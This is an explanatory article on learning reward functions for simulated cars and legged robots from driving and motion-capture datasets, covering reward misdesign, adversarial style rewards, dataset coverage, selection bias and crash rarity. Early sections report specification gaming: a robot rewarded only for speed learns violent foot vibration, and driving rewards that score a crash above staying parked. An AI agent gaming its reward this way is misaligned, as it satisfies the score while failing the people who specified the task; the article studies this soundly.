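# Driving and motion-capture datasets as training data for reward models: what they cover and what they miss

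## What it means to learn a reward from recorded behaviour

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers a scoring rule for behaviour from evidence of what people do or prefer, so that nobody has to write the rule as a formula. Some of that evidence comes from recordings. The sensors of self-driving cars log the paths of the road users around them, and motion capture tracks the joints of a moving person or animal with cameras or body-worn sensors. Engineers use such recordings to score how closely a simulated driver, an animated character or a walking robot resembles the original, and then train it to raise that score. The self-driving company Waymo's Open Motion Dataset holds more than 570 hours of traffic, while one team taught a robot to move like a dog from four and a half seconds of motion capture.

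### Policy and reward

The score is used in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For example, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to drive to a point on a map. At each step a neural network receives the car's own state, the nearest road users within 50 metres and the nearby road lines, and outputs an action. That network is the policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. The simulator then returns a number, the reward, which is +1 if the car has reached its goal, −1 if it has hit something or left the road, and 0 otherwise.

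Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ·r_t, the sum of rewards over a drive, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The network tries actions without being shown how to steer, and those that lead to higher totals become more likely. The cars in this example went through 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

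This reward specifies where the car should end up and penalises two ways of failing, but it doesn't otherwise specify how the car should get there. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent with such a reward may well learn to reach its destination in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

Legged robots show the same problem more starkly. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot only for moving at a commanded velocity. The policy learned to vibrate its feet violently against the ground. It scored very well on that reward, averaging 1.61 metres per second when commanded to move at 1.6. But its cost of transport (power divided by the product of weight and speed) ranged from 5.18 to 14.03, compared with 0.93 to 1.12 for a policy that also had a reward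 learned from recordings of a German Shepherd. The team considered the gait too violent to try on the real robot.

### Why the formula is hard to write

The obvious remedy is to add terms. The hand-written reward that Escontrela and colleagues used for comparison has 13 separately weighted style terms, including penalties on torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action and hard contact with the ground. It works reasonably well, producing a cost of transport of about 1.4 to 1.5. But it doesn't really define natural walking, because most of its terms penalise particular faults that appear when the reward has too few terms.

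Nobody seems to have a general definition of natural movement. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a paper on animating simulated characters, reviews the usual criteria: symmetry, stability and low effort. Each improves some movements, but none suits all of them. Symmetry, for example, works well for walking but poorly for throwing a punch. The balance between the criteria may also need tuning again for every task.

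Driving involves more objectives. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside the car, all of which the designer has to combine into a single number. They reviewed 19 publications that had tried to do this. For nine of the reward functions, they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher total reward. One of the nine came from a racing game, where preferring the crash is less concerning. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

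Many of these rewards also contained rules of thumb about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. Such a penalty discourages the car from changing lanes to get away from an erratic driver. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) reports that a later large survey confirmed the findings of Knox and colleagues, so the problem persists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many reward terms make tuning harder, send conflicting signals and obscure the main objective.

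Examples, on the other hand, are cheap. People who could not write down a formula for normal driving produce normal driving every day.

### What the recordings leave out

Driving and motion-capture datasets contain unlabelled behaviour, meaning recordings of what people, animals or vehicles did, without ratings of quality or statements of the goal. The word "label" can mislead here because dataset papers use it for something else. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, describes an automatic labelling system whose labels are boxes around objects. The dataset gives each road user's position, heading, size and velocity ten times a second, together with a map and the state of the traffic lights. It also marks pairs of road users that interact, but it does not rate how well anyone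 drove.

The recordings also lack drivers' goals, so simulators that need a goal have to derive one from the recorded drive. *GPUDrive* (2024), a simulator built on the Waymo data, uses each vehicle's last recorded position as its goal. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), another simulator, treats a path as on-route if it follows the same road as the recorded drive. Both are sensible workarounds, but a scenario (one short recorded traffic scene, with its map and the paths of all tracked road users) lasts only about nine seconds, so a vehicle's last recorded position is rarely its driver's destination.

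Often the actions are missing as well. A driving log shows where a car went but not what the driver did with the pedals and the wheel. The missing actions matter for behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. For cars, one can estimate acceleration and steering from consecutive positions, and *IGDrivSim* (2024) calls the calculation straightforward if an action is defined as the change in position and heading. Actions are harder to recover from motion capture. A clip holds poses, and Peng and colleagues note that the actions behind them are unknown. A simulated character with different joints and muscles may not even be able to reproduce the sequence.

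Finally, nothing in the recordings is labelled as bad. This is the sharpest difference from the data used to train chatbots. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to rank several answers that a language model had given to the same prompt. They trained a second network, the reward model, on rankings for about 33,000 prompts to predict which answer the contractors would prefer, and then used its output as the reward. Each ranking shows which answers were worse, and because a language model wrote those answers, the reward model is trained on the kinds of mistake it will later have to score.

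Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put both kinds of evidence into one formula, which makes the difference exact. Let ξ be a trajectory, meaning a whole course of behaviour, and r(ξ) its reward. Someone who compares two trajectories picks the first with probability

exp(β·r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β·r(ξ₁)) + exp(β·r(ξ₂))]

where β expresses how reliably the person picks the better one. Someone who demonstrates a trajectory ξ_D chooses it with probability

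exp(β·r(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β·r(ξ))

where the sum runs over every trajectory the person could have produced. In a comparison the rejected option is on record. In a demonstration the rejected options are everything else, whether the person weighed them up or never thought of them.

If the demonstrator chose the best of the assumed options, a demonstration carries more information than a comparison because it rules out more candidate rewards. But the inferred reward may be wrong if the assumed set of options is wrong. The assumption that people chose the best option is less plausible for traffic logs than for proper demonstrations, since nobody asked the drivers to show their best driving.

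*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of 4,021 difficult driving segments, is an exception because it includes human ratings. Trained raters scored three possible five-second continuations of each segment from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. The ratings are public only for the 479 validation segments. A prediction model generated up to 64 candidate paths for each moment, and the raters chose three of them, at least one good and the others possibly worse, so the poor examples did not have to come from recorded driving.

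### Task reward and style reward

A reward learned from unlabelled behaviour therefore cannot do the whole job, and most designs do not ask it to. Peng and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum:

r = w_G·r_G + w_S·r_S

Here r_G is the task reward, which specifies what the agent should achieve, such as reaching a target or moving at a given speed. A person writes it by hand, and it can be simple because it doesn't have to describe how the agent moves. The style reward r_S specifies how the agent should behave during the task, and it is learned from the recordings. In *AMP* (adversarial motion priors), r_S depends only on two consecutive states of the body and not on the goal, so the same style reward can be used for many tasks, and a task can be paired with different styles.

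People still choose the weights. Peng and colleagues set both to 0.5 for all their tasks; Escontrela and colleagues gave style 0.65 and the task 0.35. Because the two terms are added together, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. At a commanded speed of 1.6 metres per second, the robot with the learned style reward averaged 1.52, slightly worse than the robot that vibrated its feet. This is roughly what one would expect when a policy also has to optimise a second term. Tuning two weights is less work than tuning 13, but it probably still takes some trial and error.

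In driving, the line between "what" and "how" is harder to draw, since stopping at a red light, for example, could count as either. Cornelisse and colleagues put collisions and leaving the road into the hand-written part of the reward and relied on 30 minutes of human driving for the conventions of traffic. They cloned a policy from that data and penalised the car for straying from it. Driving among recorded traffic, the resulting car caused collisions in 0.7 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 2.1 per cent for a car trained without human data. So little data seems to have been enough partly because it did not have to convey that crashing is bad.

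### From explaining behaviour to matching it

The idea of learning a reward from behaviour is older than these datasets, and its meaning has changed over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed behaviour is good and looks for a reward that would make it the best choice. One use they had in mind was finding out what a natural system is optimising. Because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, they proposed picking one that makes the observed behaviour score as far above the alternatives as possible.

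The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) may never recover the expert's reward, but it produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by that unknown reward. This is enough for someone who only wants a competent imitator.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a reward should be computed before learning a policy, and sought to improve on two existing methods. Behaviour cloning is simple but needs a lot of data, because small errors lead the agent into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes larger errors. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by learning a reward over whole trajectories, but many of its algorithms are extremely slow because they run a full round of reinforcement learning at each step of the search for a reward.

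Their central result concerns the occupancy measure, written ρ, which records how often a policy brings about each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward and then training a policy on it comes to the same thing as solving

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

where π is the policy, E the expert, ψ* a function that penalises differences between the two occupancy measures, and H(π) a term that favours less predictable policies. Put simply, the agent should end up in the same situations, doing the same things, about as often as the expert. Their algorithm gets there by training a discriminator, a network that tells recorded behaviour from the agent's own, and rewarding the agent for behaviour that the discriminator takes for recorded. The style reward in *AMP* is a descendant of this scheme, adapted to clips without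 actions.

In 2000, Ng and Russell sought a reward that explains behaviour, which might also hold in situations nobody had recorded. The discriminator-based approach of 2016 lost that explanation. A discriminator's score measures how closely behaviour resembles the recorded data but doesn't capture why a driver braked, and its quality depends directly on what the dataset contains and how often.

### Four parts of coverage

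Coverage means which situations and behaviours a dataset contains and how often each occurs. It helps to assess each aspect of coverage separately, because a dataset can have plenty of data for one and none for another.

- **The states visited**, meaning the positions, speeds and poses that occur. When Fu and colleagues fitted their vehicle model to the recorded drives of Waymo's own cars, the strongest acceleration or braking they saw was roughly 6 metres per second squared, so harsher manoeuvres lie outside those drives. The German Shepherd clips lack the particular speeds at which the robot later had to move.

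- **The kinds of behaviour**, such as turns or gaits. In the difficult segments of *WOD-E2E*, turns at intersections make up about 30 per cent, lane changes 10.3 per cent and on-ramps 1.7 per cent. The dog paces, trots, canters and turns in place. Walking backwards is not on that list, although the robot's commands went down to −1 metre per second.

- **The surrounding conditions**: the place, the ground, the other people present. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset comes from six cities in the United States, and Ettinger and colleagues found at least one pedestrian in 57 per cent of its scenes and at least one cyclist in 16 per cent. The dog data consist of points on the animal's body, with no record of the floor, while the robot trained in simulation on surfaces from slippery to very rough.

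- **The outcomes**, including failures. Xu and colleagues searched for moments when a cyclist loses control or debris lies in the road, yet the log of each such moment holds only the one response that the car actually made. In motion capture the typical missing failure is a fall. Peng and colleagues deal with it by a hand-written rule, which on most tasks ends the attempt as soon as any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground.

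### Absent behaviour and rare behaviour

Within each of these parts, a behaviour may be absent from the dataset or present but rare, and these two problems need different fixes.

Behaviour missing from the data is a problem because a measure of resemblance cannot distinguish an unrecorded good action from a bad one. In the extreme case, which Ho and Ermon describe, any finite dataset leaves most combinations of state and action at a count of exactly zero, and a policy that matched those counts perfectly could never enter them, "simply due to lack of data". Their method therefore penalises differences smoothly instead of requiring an exact match. Smoothing helps with behaviour close to what was recorded. The robot dog followed commands at speeds its clips did not contain, presumably because they lay close to gaits that the clips did contain. It is much less clear that smoothing would help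 with an emergency swerve if every recorded car stays in its lane. The discriminator may rate a swerve that saves a pedestrian and a drunk driver's swerve as equally unlike the data.

Rare behaviour at least gives the reward model some examples to learn from, though sometimes very few. When Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of the total. If a behaviour made up the same share of a training set, a random batch of 21,120 recorded transitions, the batch size that Escontrela and colleagues used, would contain about six examples of it. A policy that never showed the behaviour would still match nearly everything else in the batch, so detecting its absence would reduce the discriminator's loss very little.

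A policy that matches the recordings also matches how often things happen in them. A car whose route is mostly freeway ramps has to merge far more often than recorded drivers do, and a reward for matching the recordings can give it a lower score for merging so often, even if it merges well.

Rare behaviour can often be made more common in the training data without new recording, either by searching a larger archive or by sampling the scarce examples more often. Ettinger and colleagues mined merges, unprotected turns and close encounters from a body of driving orders of magnitude larger than the dataset they released. The released scenes therefore no longer occur in the proportions of ordinary traffic, and a reward trained on them treats the mined proportions as normal. Behaviour that is absent from the recordings requires new examples or a hand-written term in the task reward.

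## Choosing a driving dataset

Whether a behaviour is absent from the training data or just rare depends first on the choice of dataset. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is the obvious place to start. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) calls it a dominant source for research on how self-driving cars behave in traffic, partly because two of its main rivals no longer receive updates.

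### What the Waymo dataset contains

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset consists of 103,354 segments, each with 20 seconds of traffic sampled ten times a second. Waymo's cars recorded them on about 1,750 km of different roads in San Francisco, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Seattle and Detroit. Waymo also cuts the segments into nine-second scenarios, which most training code loads.

Every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist the sensors detected has its own track, with time steps flagged where there was no measurement. According to Waymo's *Motion*, the official description of the format, the map gives lane centres and boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, speed bumps, stop signs and driveway entrances. Waymo counts 10.8 million tracks, or about 104 per segment. A track lasts 7.04 seconds on average, so about 37 road users are in view at any moment.

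Time starts at zero in every scene and the origin of the coordinates is arbitrary, so a track doesn't show the hour or the city. The documented fields don't include the weather either, so a reward model trained on these tracks can learn that some people leave more room than others, but not that people leave more room on a wet road.

The recording cars drove partly under human control and partly by themselves, and Waymo does not mark which parts were human-driven. This would be a serious flaw in a reward for human-like driving if the recording cars supplied most of the examples, but the usual training set-up already leaves most of their tracks out. Each training scene has a list of tracks for models to predict, and Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, found that most of these lists omit the recording car. Keeping only the scenes whose list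 included it cut the training set from about 487,000 scenes to about 50,000. The recording car's remaining tracks are easy to remove because one field identifies them.

The recording car's behaviour is old. Zhang and colleagues point out that the segments have stayed the same since 2021, while later versions added map details, sensor data and other information about the same scenes. One addition helps with the missing goals: in October 2025 Waymo released the valid routes that the recording car could have taken and marked which of them were on its route. Before that, Zhou and colleagues had to invent destinations by searching the map for places the car could have reached by turning, changing lanes or going straight. The new routes cover only the recording car, so the other drivers' goals remain unknown.

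### How Waymo chose the scenes

Ettinger and colleagues mined their archive with database queries, which they built from conditions such as "agent A changed lanes at time t". The queries looked for nine kinds of interaction between two road users:

- merges
- lane changes
- unprotected turns
- left turns at intersections
- right turns at intersections
- encounters between a vehicle and a pedestrian
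- encounters between a vehicle and a cyclist
- close proximity
- high acceleration

The interaction lies near the ten-second mark of its segment.

Waymo (2021) explained that most day-to-day driving is uneventful and therefore uninformative for a system that has to predict unusual situations. That is a good reason to favor eventful driving in a prediction dataset, but uneventful driving is a large part of what a reward model for driving style has to learn.

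Selecting only busy places would do limited harm, because an agent that trains in the same places faces the same mix of situations. But Waymo's queries also selected by what drivers did, which changes how often each choice appears in the data. Suppose 5,000 drivers come up behind a slow van, and 100 change lanes while the rest wait. A search keeps all 100 lane changes, but only the one in a hundred waiting cases that happen to contain some other interaction. The dataset then has 100 drivers who changed lanes and 49 who waited, so thera​te of lane changes rises from 2 per cent to 67 per cent.

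These numbers are invented, and the real distortion is hard to work out from outside. The documented format has no field for how common a scene was in the archive, so users have no direct way to weight the scenes back to their natural proportions. The older *Argoverse* (2019) tracked vehicles over 1,006 hours of driving and found interesting behaviour in 320 of them. Keeping only those 320 hours makes a behaviour that occurs nowhere else about three times as common. Waymo kept a far smaller share of its archive, so its distortion could be much stronger.

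The distortion also depends on which tracks are used for training. The queries picked two road users per segment, and the other hundred or so just happened to be in the scene. The driving of those others should be closer to normal, although they come from busier scenes than average. The tracks that Ettinger and colleagues chose for prediction in their standard tests are much less ordinary, because they favoured road users that turned or changed speed. Assuming that each of these vehicles keeps its current velocity gives an average error of 11 metres over the next eight seconds. For a style reward, it therefore seems safer to train on all moving vehicles and treat the selected ones as extra examples of rare behaviour.

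### Hours of driving and hours of training data

The number of training examples is a poor guide to how much driving the dataset contains. Its 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each add up to about 574 hours, and the training portion is 70 per cent of that, or about 402 hours. The 487,000 nine-second training windows that Zhou and colleagues used add up to about 1,220 hours, because the windows overlap and each recorded second appears in about three of them on average. *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on predicting traffic, reports 1.1 million windows in the whole dataset, which would be 2,750 hours.

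Overlapping windows change the frequencies again. If nine-second windows start evenly throughout a 20-second segment, 82 per cent of them (9/11) include the ten-second mark, but only 9 per cent (1/11) include the moment one second after the start. The selected interaction lies in the middle of the segment, so it appears even more often in the training data.

Waymo also provides the uncut segments, and drawing windows from these can give every recorded second equal weight. All windows from one segment should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the discriminator is tested on seconds of driving that were also in its training data.

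### The alternatives

The table compares Waymo's dataset with five others. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which a robotaxi developer built for testing software that plans a car's path. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor to *Argoverse*. INTERACTION is a set of drone recordings, and its figures come from Ettinger and colleagues. The chip maker NVIDIA describes its driving data in *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* (2026). *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes footage from the company NATIX.

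| Dataset | Hours | Places | Viewpoint | Who was driving | Clip length | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 | 6 US cities | Sensors on a car | People and software, unmarked | 20 s, also cut to 9 s | Non-commercial |
| nuPlan | 1,282 | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Sensors on a car | People | Tagged intervals of varying length | Check with publisher |
| Argoverse 2 (motion forecasting) | 763 | 6 US cities | Sensors on a car | People and software | 11 s | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 (non-commercial) |
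| INTERACTION | 16.5 | 6 cities in 4 countries | Drone | Passing traffic | Uncut; tracks average 19.8 s | Check with publisher |
| NVIDIA Physical AI | 1,727 | Over 2,500 cities in 25 countries | Sensors on a car | Check with publisher | 20 s | Vehicle development with NVIDIA technology; 12 months |
| NATIX | About 5,500, of which 100 public by August 2026 | 28 countries | Cameras on a car | Check with publisher | About 1 minute | Check with publisher |

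Total hours are probably the least useful figure for comparing driving datasets, though they are the most prominent. A dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft has 1,118 hours, but all from one ten-kilometre stretch of road. Argoverse 2 has 763 hours from 2,220 km of road, and its scenarios do not overlap, so no driving is counted twice.

Of the driving datasets, nuPlan describes its drivers most clearly, which matters for a reward that should reflect how people drive. Karnchanachari and colleagues used only human drivers because automated driving might lead a planner to imitate "less desirable driving behavior". They told the drivers to drive naturally and safely, and gave each a start, a destination and a known route. The recording cars' paths are therefore closer to proper demonstrations than ordinary traffic logs are. However, the drivers were professionals on typical robotaxi routes,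 such as those between the hotels and casinos of Las Vegas. The instruction to drive safely may also have made them less impatient than drivers in normal traffic.

*PAVE* (2025) labels each segment as human or automated. It has about 40 hours of human driving and more than 100 hours of automated driving in production cars from Tesla, XPeng and other makers, recorded in seven cities in China and the United States. The labels would let researchers train a reward model on the human segments alone, or test how well it distinguishes human from automated driving.

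The newest releases are large, but a reward model can't use most of them directly. The style rewards described so far take positions and speeds as input, while these datasets consist mainly of video and other raw sensor data. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), a review of datasets for recognising objects in traffic, counted no object classes for NVIDIA's dataset because none were available. NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a subset of about 1,100 clips, has boxes around objects but totals only about six hours. For the remaining clips, a reward designer would first have to detect and track the other road users, which would add errors.

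The same applies to comma1M, a collection of one-minute segments recorded by devices in private cars during everyday use. Its description, as reproduced by AlphaNeural, mentions road video and the car's own location. If the "1M" in the name means a million segments, the dataset contains about 16,700 hours of driving.

A licence can rule out a dataset regardless of what the data covers. The Waymo and Argoverse 2 licences prohibit commercial use, and Waymo's also prohibits using the data to evaluate the real-life performance of any vehicle. NVIDIA allows commercial use, but only for developing automated driving with NVIDIA technology, so a general study of reward learning may not be permitted. Its licence expires twelve months after the download, and the user must then destroy all copies. The licence also forbids derivative works, so it is best to ask a lawyer before training starts whether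 a trained reward model counts as one.

### What varies and what is missing

**Manoeuvres.** Most driving in these datasets is straight, even after researchers select which scenarios to include. Wilson and colleagues scored road users on features such as their type, their motion and the complexity of the map, and built each scenario around the highest-scoring one. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) sorts the 24,984 road users at the centre of the test scenarios by manoeuvre. About 74 per cent went straight, 13 per cent turned and 2 per cent stayed still, with the rest in between or undefined. U-turns are rare in Waymo's data, so Ettinger and colleagues score predictions separately for each path shape to keep results on common shapes from hiding failures on rare ones.

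**Pedestrians, cyclists and unusual vehicles.** In the same Argoverse 2 test set, 92 per cent of the central road users are cars, buses or other vehicles, 6 per cent are pedestrians and just under 2 per cent ride a bicycle or motorcycle. Waymo's interactive validation set is better balanced, with a pedestrian in 14.9 per cent of its selected interactions and a cyclist in 7.6 per cent. However, Waymo uses only three object types, so a reward model has to tell a bus from a car by its size, whereas Argoverse 2 labels buses and motorcyclists separately. Training a model to drive a bus will be harder, because *Towards Safer Cities* reports finding no large public dataset for city buses.

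**Road types.** *MotionLM* describes Waymo's data as urban and suburban driving. *CAMNet* (2025), which combines Argoverse 2 with data from Modena in Italy, notes that roundabouts are less common in the United States than in Europe. INTERACTION's makers chose to record at locations such as roundabouts and at times such as rush hour. But the dataset includes only 2 km of road, so a model may learn driving habits specific to a few roundabouts.

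**Weather and light.** Waymo recorded day and night. Wilson and colleagues included conditions from snow to sunshine. Karnchanachari and colleagues left heavy rain and night out of nuPlan because both would have made their tracking of other road users less accurate. A reward model trained on nuPlan therefore has no examples of how people drive in the dark, and may give a low score to a car that sensibly slows down at night.

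**Countries and driving cultures.** Waymo and Argoverse 2 cover only the United States, and driving conventions differ even between American cities. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention double parking in Boston and a Pittsburgh custom about who goes first when a car turns left. A model trained on several cities without being told which city each example comes from learns a mixture of conventions that may be normal in none of them. nuPlan also includes Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, which makes the problem worse if the model isn't told which side of the road is correct.

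Data from elsewhere exist but are often narrow. *COTTA* (2026) studies transfer from Argoverse 2 to a South Korean dataset of 20,739 six-second samples, or about 35 hours if they don't overlap. Two cars recorded them on fixed routes in two cities. NATIX covers 28 countries, all but Japan in Europe and North America, so a reward model trained on that footage would have no examples from India or Brazil.

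**Whole trips.** Zhang and colleagues object that short clips cut off the history of a drive, so one cannot reconstruct a sequence of lane changes or how a driver's following distance changes over several traffic lights. A reward model trained on short clips can only judge what fits in one clip, so a car that circles the same block all afternoon may look normal to it.

*The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) offers freeway tracks of up to 4.5 km, which take three minutes to drive at 90 km/h. Its recordings come from weekday morning rush hours in good weather, so the tracks are longer but the conditions less varied. nuPlan's fixed destinations also help, but they are more useful for learning how people follow a given route than how they choose one.

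### How many crashes to expect

A crash is the outcome that a driving reward most needs to get right, and the recordings contain almost none. A rough calculation shows why. Wilson and colleagues found that moving vehicles in Argoverse 2's sensor recordings averaged 7.27 metres per second, or about 16 miles per hour. If Waymo's recording cars drove at that speed throughout, they covered

574 h × 16.3 mph ≈ 9,300 miles.

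If human drivers have c crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes in the dataset is 0.0093 × c. Assuming a round c = 5 gives about 0.05, or a one-in-twenty chance that the dataset contains a crash. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the inputs, since the expected number is still below 0.1 at 30 miles per hour. At the lower speed, it would reach one only if people crashed every 9,300 miles, which for many drivers would mean about once a year.

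Counting the surrounding vehicles raises the estimate about tenfold. The 10.8 million tracks, at 7.04 seconds each, total roughly 21,100 hours, but many belong to parked cars. Only about 28 per cent of vehicles in the Argoverse 2 recordings were moving. The same share here would give 5,900 hours and 96,000 miles, or about half a crash at the same assumed rate. This is probably a little high, because the tracks include pedestrians and cyclists. Even if every track belonged to a moving vehicle, the estimate would be only 1.7 crashes.

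The calculation assumes ordinary driving, but Waymo searched its archive for close encounters and high accelerations. If the archive was a hundred times the size of the release, we would expect its recording cars to have had about five crashes, and the search might have kept all of them. However, none of the nine categories is a collision. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded drives in 3,888 test scenarios, the recording car's box overlapped another object in about four of them (0.1 per cent), and some or all of these overlaps may be errors in the boxes.

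Recording more hours would add crashes only slowly. UDRIVE, a European study and one of the largest collections that *CROWD* (2026) lists, recorded more than 88,000 hours using cameras and sensors in cars, trucks and powered two-wheelers. At the same speed and crash rate, that would be about 1.4 million miles and seven crashes.

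## Checking driving logs against everyday driving

Counting hours and crashes shows how much driving a log contains, but not whether the recorded cars move as real cars do. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, software estimated the position of every surrounding road user from laser scans, and Waymo publishes no independent measurements to check those estimates against. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the dataset with driving they had filmed themselves.

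### Helicopter footage from Phoenix

In late January 2023, the team followed driverless robotaxis through Phoenix and nearby Chandler in a helicopter carrying an 8K camera at 500 feet. They flew in sunny weather between 11 am and 5 pm, and each run covered about 12 miles of road. Software found the vehicles in every frame, tracked them and converted their positions to map coordinates.

To measure the error in these tracks, the team picked 40 points along a 2.2 km stretch of road and noted by eye when vehicles passed them. They then compared the tracked and true distances for 60 pairs of these passings. The error along the road averaged 0.28 metres with a standard deviation of 1.08 metres, and the sideways error had a standard deviation of 0.53 metres. Dividing each error by the elapsed time gave a speed error with a standard deviation of 0.06 metres per second.

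That last figure is probably too favourable for the later comparisons, which use instantaneous speeds. Many of the intervals lasted more than 45 seconds, and a small error in average speed over that time doesn't guarantee a small error at any one instant.

### Headways at traffic lights

The first comparison is of discharge headway, the time between one car and the next crossing a fixed line after a light turns green. For Phoenix, the team measured 127 headways by hand from video, to within about a tenth of a second. For Waymo's data, they took queues that were already stopped when a clip began and computed when each car's front bumper crossed the stop line, which gave 2,030 headways.

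In the direct comparison, the two sets of headways did not differ detectably for human drivers following other human drivers (p = 0.125) or for human drivers following a robotaxi. They differed only for robotaxis following human drivers. Those headways were about two seconds in Phoenix, shorter than any in Waymo's data, but the Phoenix data included only seven of them.

Because the Phoenix sample was small, Zhang and colleagues also compared the human drivers in Waymo's data with those in a 2005 study by Lin and Thomas, which used traffic cameras at three American intersections.

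| Place in queue | Lin and Thomas, mean headway | Waymo data, mean headway | Headways in Waymo data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.31 s | 2.89 s | 1,031 |
| 3 | 2.11 s | 2.49 s | 448 |
| 4 | 1.99 s | 2.15 s | 207 |
| 5 | 1.89 s | 2.17 s | 70 |
| 6 | 1.86 s | 2.21 s | 23 |

Waymo's headways are longer at every place in the queue, and each difference is statistically significant. However, the figure for the second car depends heavily on where the timing line is. Suppose two cars accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the second starts 7.5 metres behind the first and one second later. The headway is 3.7 seconds if the timing line is level with the first car's bumper, but 2.3 seconds if the line is five metres further on.

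The team timed Waymo's cars at the stop line but used another line in Phoenix, where some cars waited with their bumpers past the stop line. This could explain part of the difference between Phoenix and Waymo, and also part of the 0.58-second difference from the older study if Lin and Thomas used a different line. The choice of line matters much less for cars further back in the queue, which cross it at speed. The differences for those cars are 0.16 to 0.35 seconds, which seems a safer estimate, though it is based on fewer cars.

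### Braking and lane changes

For braking, the team first looked for episodes in which one vehicle followed another for at least ten seconds, no more than 50 metres behind. They found 143 in Phoenix and 47,826 in Waymo's data. They then kept the parts where the follower slowed to a stop behind the leader, and dropped those that ended with a gap of more than four metres, since the follower might have stopped for something else. This left 38 segments from Phoenix and 775 from Waymo.

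Their first test divided the gap, the relative speed and the follower's speed into 4,096 combinations, and counted how often one combination followed another in Waymo's segments. Based on these counts, the average step from one combination to the next had a probability of 0.75 in Waymo's segments and 0.63 in Phoenix's. Probabilities estimated from Waymo's segments will fit those segments better, and the team considered this result inconclusive by itself. They put more weight on the finding that the typical step had a probability below 0.3 in five of the 38 Phoenix segments.

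The second test used dynamic time warping, which stretches two sequences in time until they line up as well as possible and then adds up the remaining differences. Noise in the helicopter tracks would inflate this distance. To correct for it, the team added noise of known size, measured how much the distance grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. After this correction, the average distance between a Phoenix segment and a Waymo segment was 0.22 greater, on the test's scale, than the average distance between two Waymo segments. The team shuffled the labels of the pairs 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a difference that large.

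They analyzed lane changes the same way, using 13 from Phoenix and 200 from Waymo, all with one car ahead and one behind in the target lane. The difference was 0.18 (p = 0.0086).

These p-values overstate the certainty. Each of the 38 Phoenix segments appears in 775 of the 29,450 pairs with Waymo's segments, so the pairs are far from independent. Shuffling whole segments would have been a fairer test.

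Zhang and colleagues conclude that Waymo's data underrepresent short headways and abrupt braking. The headway data support the first claim directly, though imperfectly. The evidence on braking is weaker, because a warping distance measures how much the Phoenix stops differed from Waymo's but not whether they were harder, and the comparison did not include deceleration. The Phoenix segments also lasted longer, averaging 9.0 seconds against Waymo's 6.3, when sharper braking would be expected to make them shorter.

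The team notes that Waymo recorded its data before 2021, and that robotaxi software had changed a great deal by 2023. It also notes that the footage comes from one metropolitan area, while the dataset covers six cities, and that an overhead camera makes different errors from sensors on a car, whose view other vehicles can block. The team therefore does not attribute the differences to any single cause. It claims only that some ordinary robotaxi driving from 2023 lies outside the range of behaviour in the dataset. If so, a reward for resembling the dataset would mark some normal driving as unusual.

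### Who was driving the recording car

The comparison of robotaxis is also uncertain because papers disagree about whether a person drove the recording car in Waymo's data. Zhang and colleagues treat the car as driven by software, but Cornelisse and colleagues treat its path as human driving and used it for the 30 minutes of human data in their self-play experiment.

Waymo's own documentation supports neither reading, since Waymo's *FAQ* confirms that the dataset mixes the two and that users cannot tell them apart.

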